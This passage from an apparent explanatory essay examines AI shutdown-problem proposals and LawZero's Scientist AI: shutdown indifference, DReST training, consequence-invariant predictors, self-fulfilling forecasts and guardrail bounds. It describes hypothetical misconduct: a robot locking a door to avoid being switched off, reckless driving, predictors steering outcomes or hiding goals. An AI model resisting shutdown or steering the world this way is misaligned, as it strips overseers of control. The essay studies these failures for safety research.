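V(a) = Σ w_l × E[u | a, length l], summed over the possible lengths l

The weights w_l are the same for every action, whereas an ordinary maximiser would use the probability P(l | a), which can vary with the action.

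Suppose an engineer plans to switch a delivery robot off at noon. She succeeds with probability 0.9 if the robot leaves the control room open and 0.1 if it locks the door. In the last column, each length has a weight of one half.

| Action | Chance of shutdown at noon | Parcels if off at noon | Parcels if on until evening | Ordinary expected utility | Value ignoring lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
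| Leave the door open | 0.9 | 4 | 10 | 4.6 | 7 |
| Lock it at no cost | 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 9.4 | 7 |
| Lock it and lose a delivery | 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 6 |

Leaving the door open raises the chance of an early shutdown from 0.1 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. An ordinary maximiser locks the door even if it loses a delivery by doing so. Thornley's agent is indifferent between locking the door and leaving it open if it loses nothing by locking it. If it would lose anything, it leaves the door open. Its rulebook still contains both probabilities, and it could report them if asked.

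Indifference has the same weakness here as in Armstrong's example, where the AI would cut the wire if this saved it some effort. The robot would lock a door if this happened to protect a parcel from the rain. The robot could also become careless. Suppose speeding gets one more parcel delivered by noon and one more by evening, but raises the chance of a wreck at noon from 0.1 to 0.9. If a wreck counts as the end of the history, the robot values speeding at 8 and driving carefully at 7. The designer can avoid this by measuring a history's length up to when someone presses the shutdown button. A wrecked robot's history then continues without deliveries, which lowers the value of speeding.

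Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents along these lines in gridworlds, where an agent collects coins and can step on buttons that make the game longer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes two measures, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible game length. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. Their reward function, DReST, gives the agent less reward for repeating a game length.

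To see why this encourages random choice, suppose an agent plays two games, can earn 1 in either a short or a long game, and loses a tenth of the second reward if it repeats the first length. Always choosing long games earns 1.9. An agent that can't remember the first game can't alternate on purpose, but if it picks each length with probability one half, it repeats itself half the time and earns 1.95 on average. The gridworld agents came close to the maximum on both measures. This is encouraging, but choosing between long and short games at random is much simpler than ignoring a change in the probability of shutdown while running a delivery business.

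### Consequence invariance

Thornley's agent still has a goal, which is to deliver parcels. LawZero, a non-profit organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a system that has no preferences about the world. The central part of its Scientist AI is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

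The predictor is trained to match a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset. For most text, the dataset records only that somebody wrote it, so the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. The predictor can therefore learn that people write about wanting power without learning to write as if it wanted power itself.

Bengio and colleagues also require the training to be consequence-invariant. Nothing in the objective, the rule for updating the network, or the choice of which saved version to keep may favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. This excludes

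- reinforcement learning from the results of the system's own outputs, including rewards for answers that please people
- objectives that plan for future performance
- choosing between saved versions by how accurate their published forecasts turned out to be.

A test of accuracy is excluded because it can favor a forecast that causes harm. Suppose a bank's customers stay calm if the published chance of its failing this month is below one half, and the bank then fails with probability 0.05. If the published chance is one half or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Both 0.05 and 0.99 are accurate forecasts once published. But the expected squared error of an accurate forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the first and 0.0099 for the second. A developer who kept the version with the smaller error would keep the one that publishes 0.99 and causes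 the rush, because the bank's fate is then easier to predict. LawZero's own example is a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match.

A consequence-invariant predictor may have all this information about the bank, but it is not rewarded for choosing the answer that leads to the more predictable result. If the bank later fails, the failure can be included as an ordinary fact in the dataset for a future training run, but it must not be used to reward or penalise the predictor for its forecast.

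Bengio and colleagues have a mathematical version of the requirement as well. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior's probabilities. Applying σ to the questions turns a predictor Q into another predictor, σQ. The training objective J is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

J(σQ) = J(Q)

The training process must likewise be as likely to go from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′.

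A simplified version of one of their examples shows what this does. A number z goes up or down by 1 at each step, and it goes up with whatever probability the predictor announces, provided that this is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range comes true, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another. A predictor could push the number towards 5 by announcing 3/4 whenever it is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Now let σ swap up with down and z with −z. A predictor that σ leaves unchanged must satisfy

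Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

The predictor that steers towards 5 announces 3/4 at both 3 and −3, so it fails the condition. One that steers towards 0 announces 1/4 at 3 and 3/4 at −3, so it passes. The condition therefore rules out steering only when the target breaks a symmetry in the prior, a limit that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't expect a half-trained predictor to satisfy the condition, since its errors will be lopsided, so they impose the condition only on the training. It is still an open question exactly how the mathematical condition relates to the plain-language rule.

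### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The bank's customers will read the forecast, so the predictor has to account for its own influence. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose asking only counterfactual questions during training, such as "if you were to answer q, how likely would the bank be to fail?" The correct reply is 0.05 for q = 0.2 and 0.99 for q = 0.7. These replies don't depend on what the predictor actually announces, so it can't improve its score by announcing something else.

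A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that would still be right after publication. In symbols, it needs a q such that

q = Q(Y | the system announces q)

where Y is the event in question. The bank has two solutions, 0.05 and 0.99, and somebody has to decide between them. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower probability of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice could instead be blind to consequences, for example by taking the forecast that commits least about the future. With these numbers, both rules pick 0.05. But if a calm bank failed with probability 0.01 and a panicked one with probability 0.9, the least committal forecast would be 0.9, and publishing it would start the panic. Being blind to consequences doesn't make a rule harmless.

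No forecast for the junction matches the risk that results from it. A forecast of 0.2 or more brings the repair crew and cuts the risk to 0.05, while anything lower leaves the risk at 0.4. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to choose the forecast with roughly the smallest gap between forecast and resulting risk. Here that forecast is 0.2, with a gap of 0.15. The counterfactual oracle would have forecast 0.4. Either forecast gets the junction repaired, but both are higher than the remaining risk of 0.05.

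Fornasiere and colleagues admit that ensuring the predictor answers these counterfactual questions accurately is an open problem. A bank publishes only one forecast in a given month, so the records don't show what would have followed a different one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle has an easier task, because it only has to predict what happens when nobody reads its answer, and it sometimes observes that case. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which published predictions influence the results, and adding these to the data. It is unclear how much a predictor could learn about a real bank run from these toy situations.

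### What the safety argument assumes

A network might also acquire a goal that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues answer this worry with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, even through a safety filter, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. If randomly initialised networks were sorted into narrow bands by their distance from the training target, R would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

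Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. For example, a predictor that vets a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users before it caused large-scale harm. If 1% of the networks in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call this number illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem. They are right not to, because a network with a hidden goal would make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason.

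Such networks may still be extremely rare before training, so the argument depends heavily on C. Consequence invariance removes any direct reward for steering the world, which is a good reason to expect C to be smaller than under reinforcement learning, but it doesn't tell us how small. If the abilities that make a network good at prediction also make hidden goals more likely, C could be large even if nobody rewarded a goal. The theorem assumes that C is finite, and nobody can calculate either C or R directly. Researchers could refute a small R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training losses, but a search that found none wouldn't prove that R is small.

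The safety filter, or guardrail, does take consequences into account. It uses the predictor to compare the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it, and it blocks the answer if the difference is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing that answer would cause harm, and the system returns no prediction.

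Many answers that each pass the guardrail could together create an unacceptable risk. Suppose the guardrail blocks only answers that raise the log-odds of some harm by 0.5 or more, and each answer raises them by 0.1. If these effects add up, forty answers raise the log-odds by 4, which takes a 1% risk to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that even an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would stay within the overall limit. Their guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, dangers that the dataset doesn't reveal, deliberate misuse, or the interaction of several predictors.

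It also doesn't cover agents that people build around the predictor. A delivery company could ask the predictor for the chance of arriving on time by each route and send its robot along the route with the higher chance. The predictor would then be the robot's rulebook, and the company would have supplied U1 as its utility function. Unless someone has listed crushed tulips as a harm, the guardrail allows honest answers about both routes, and the robot drives across the flower bed in dry weather.
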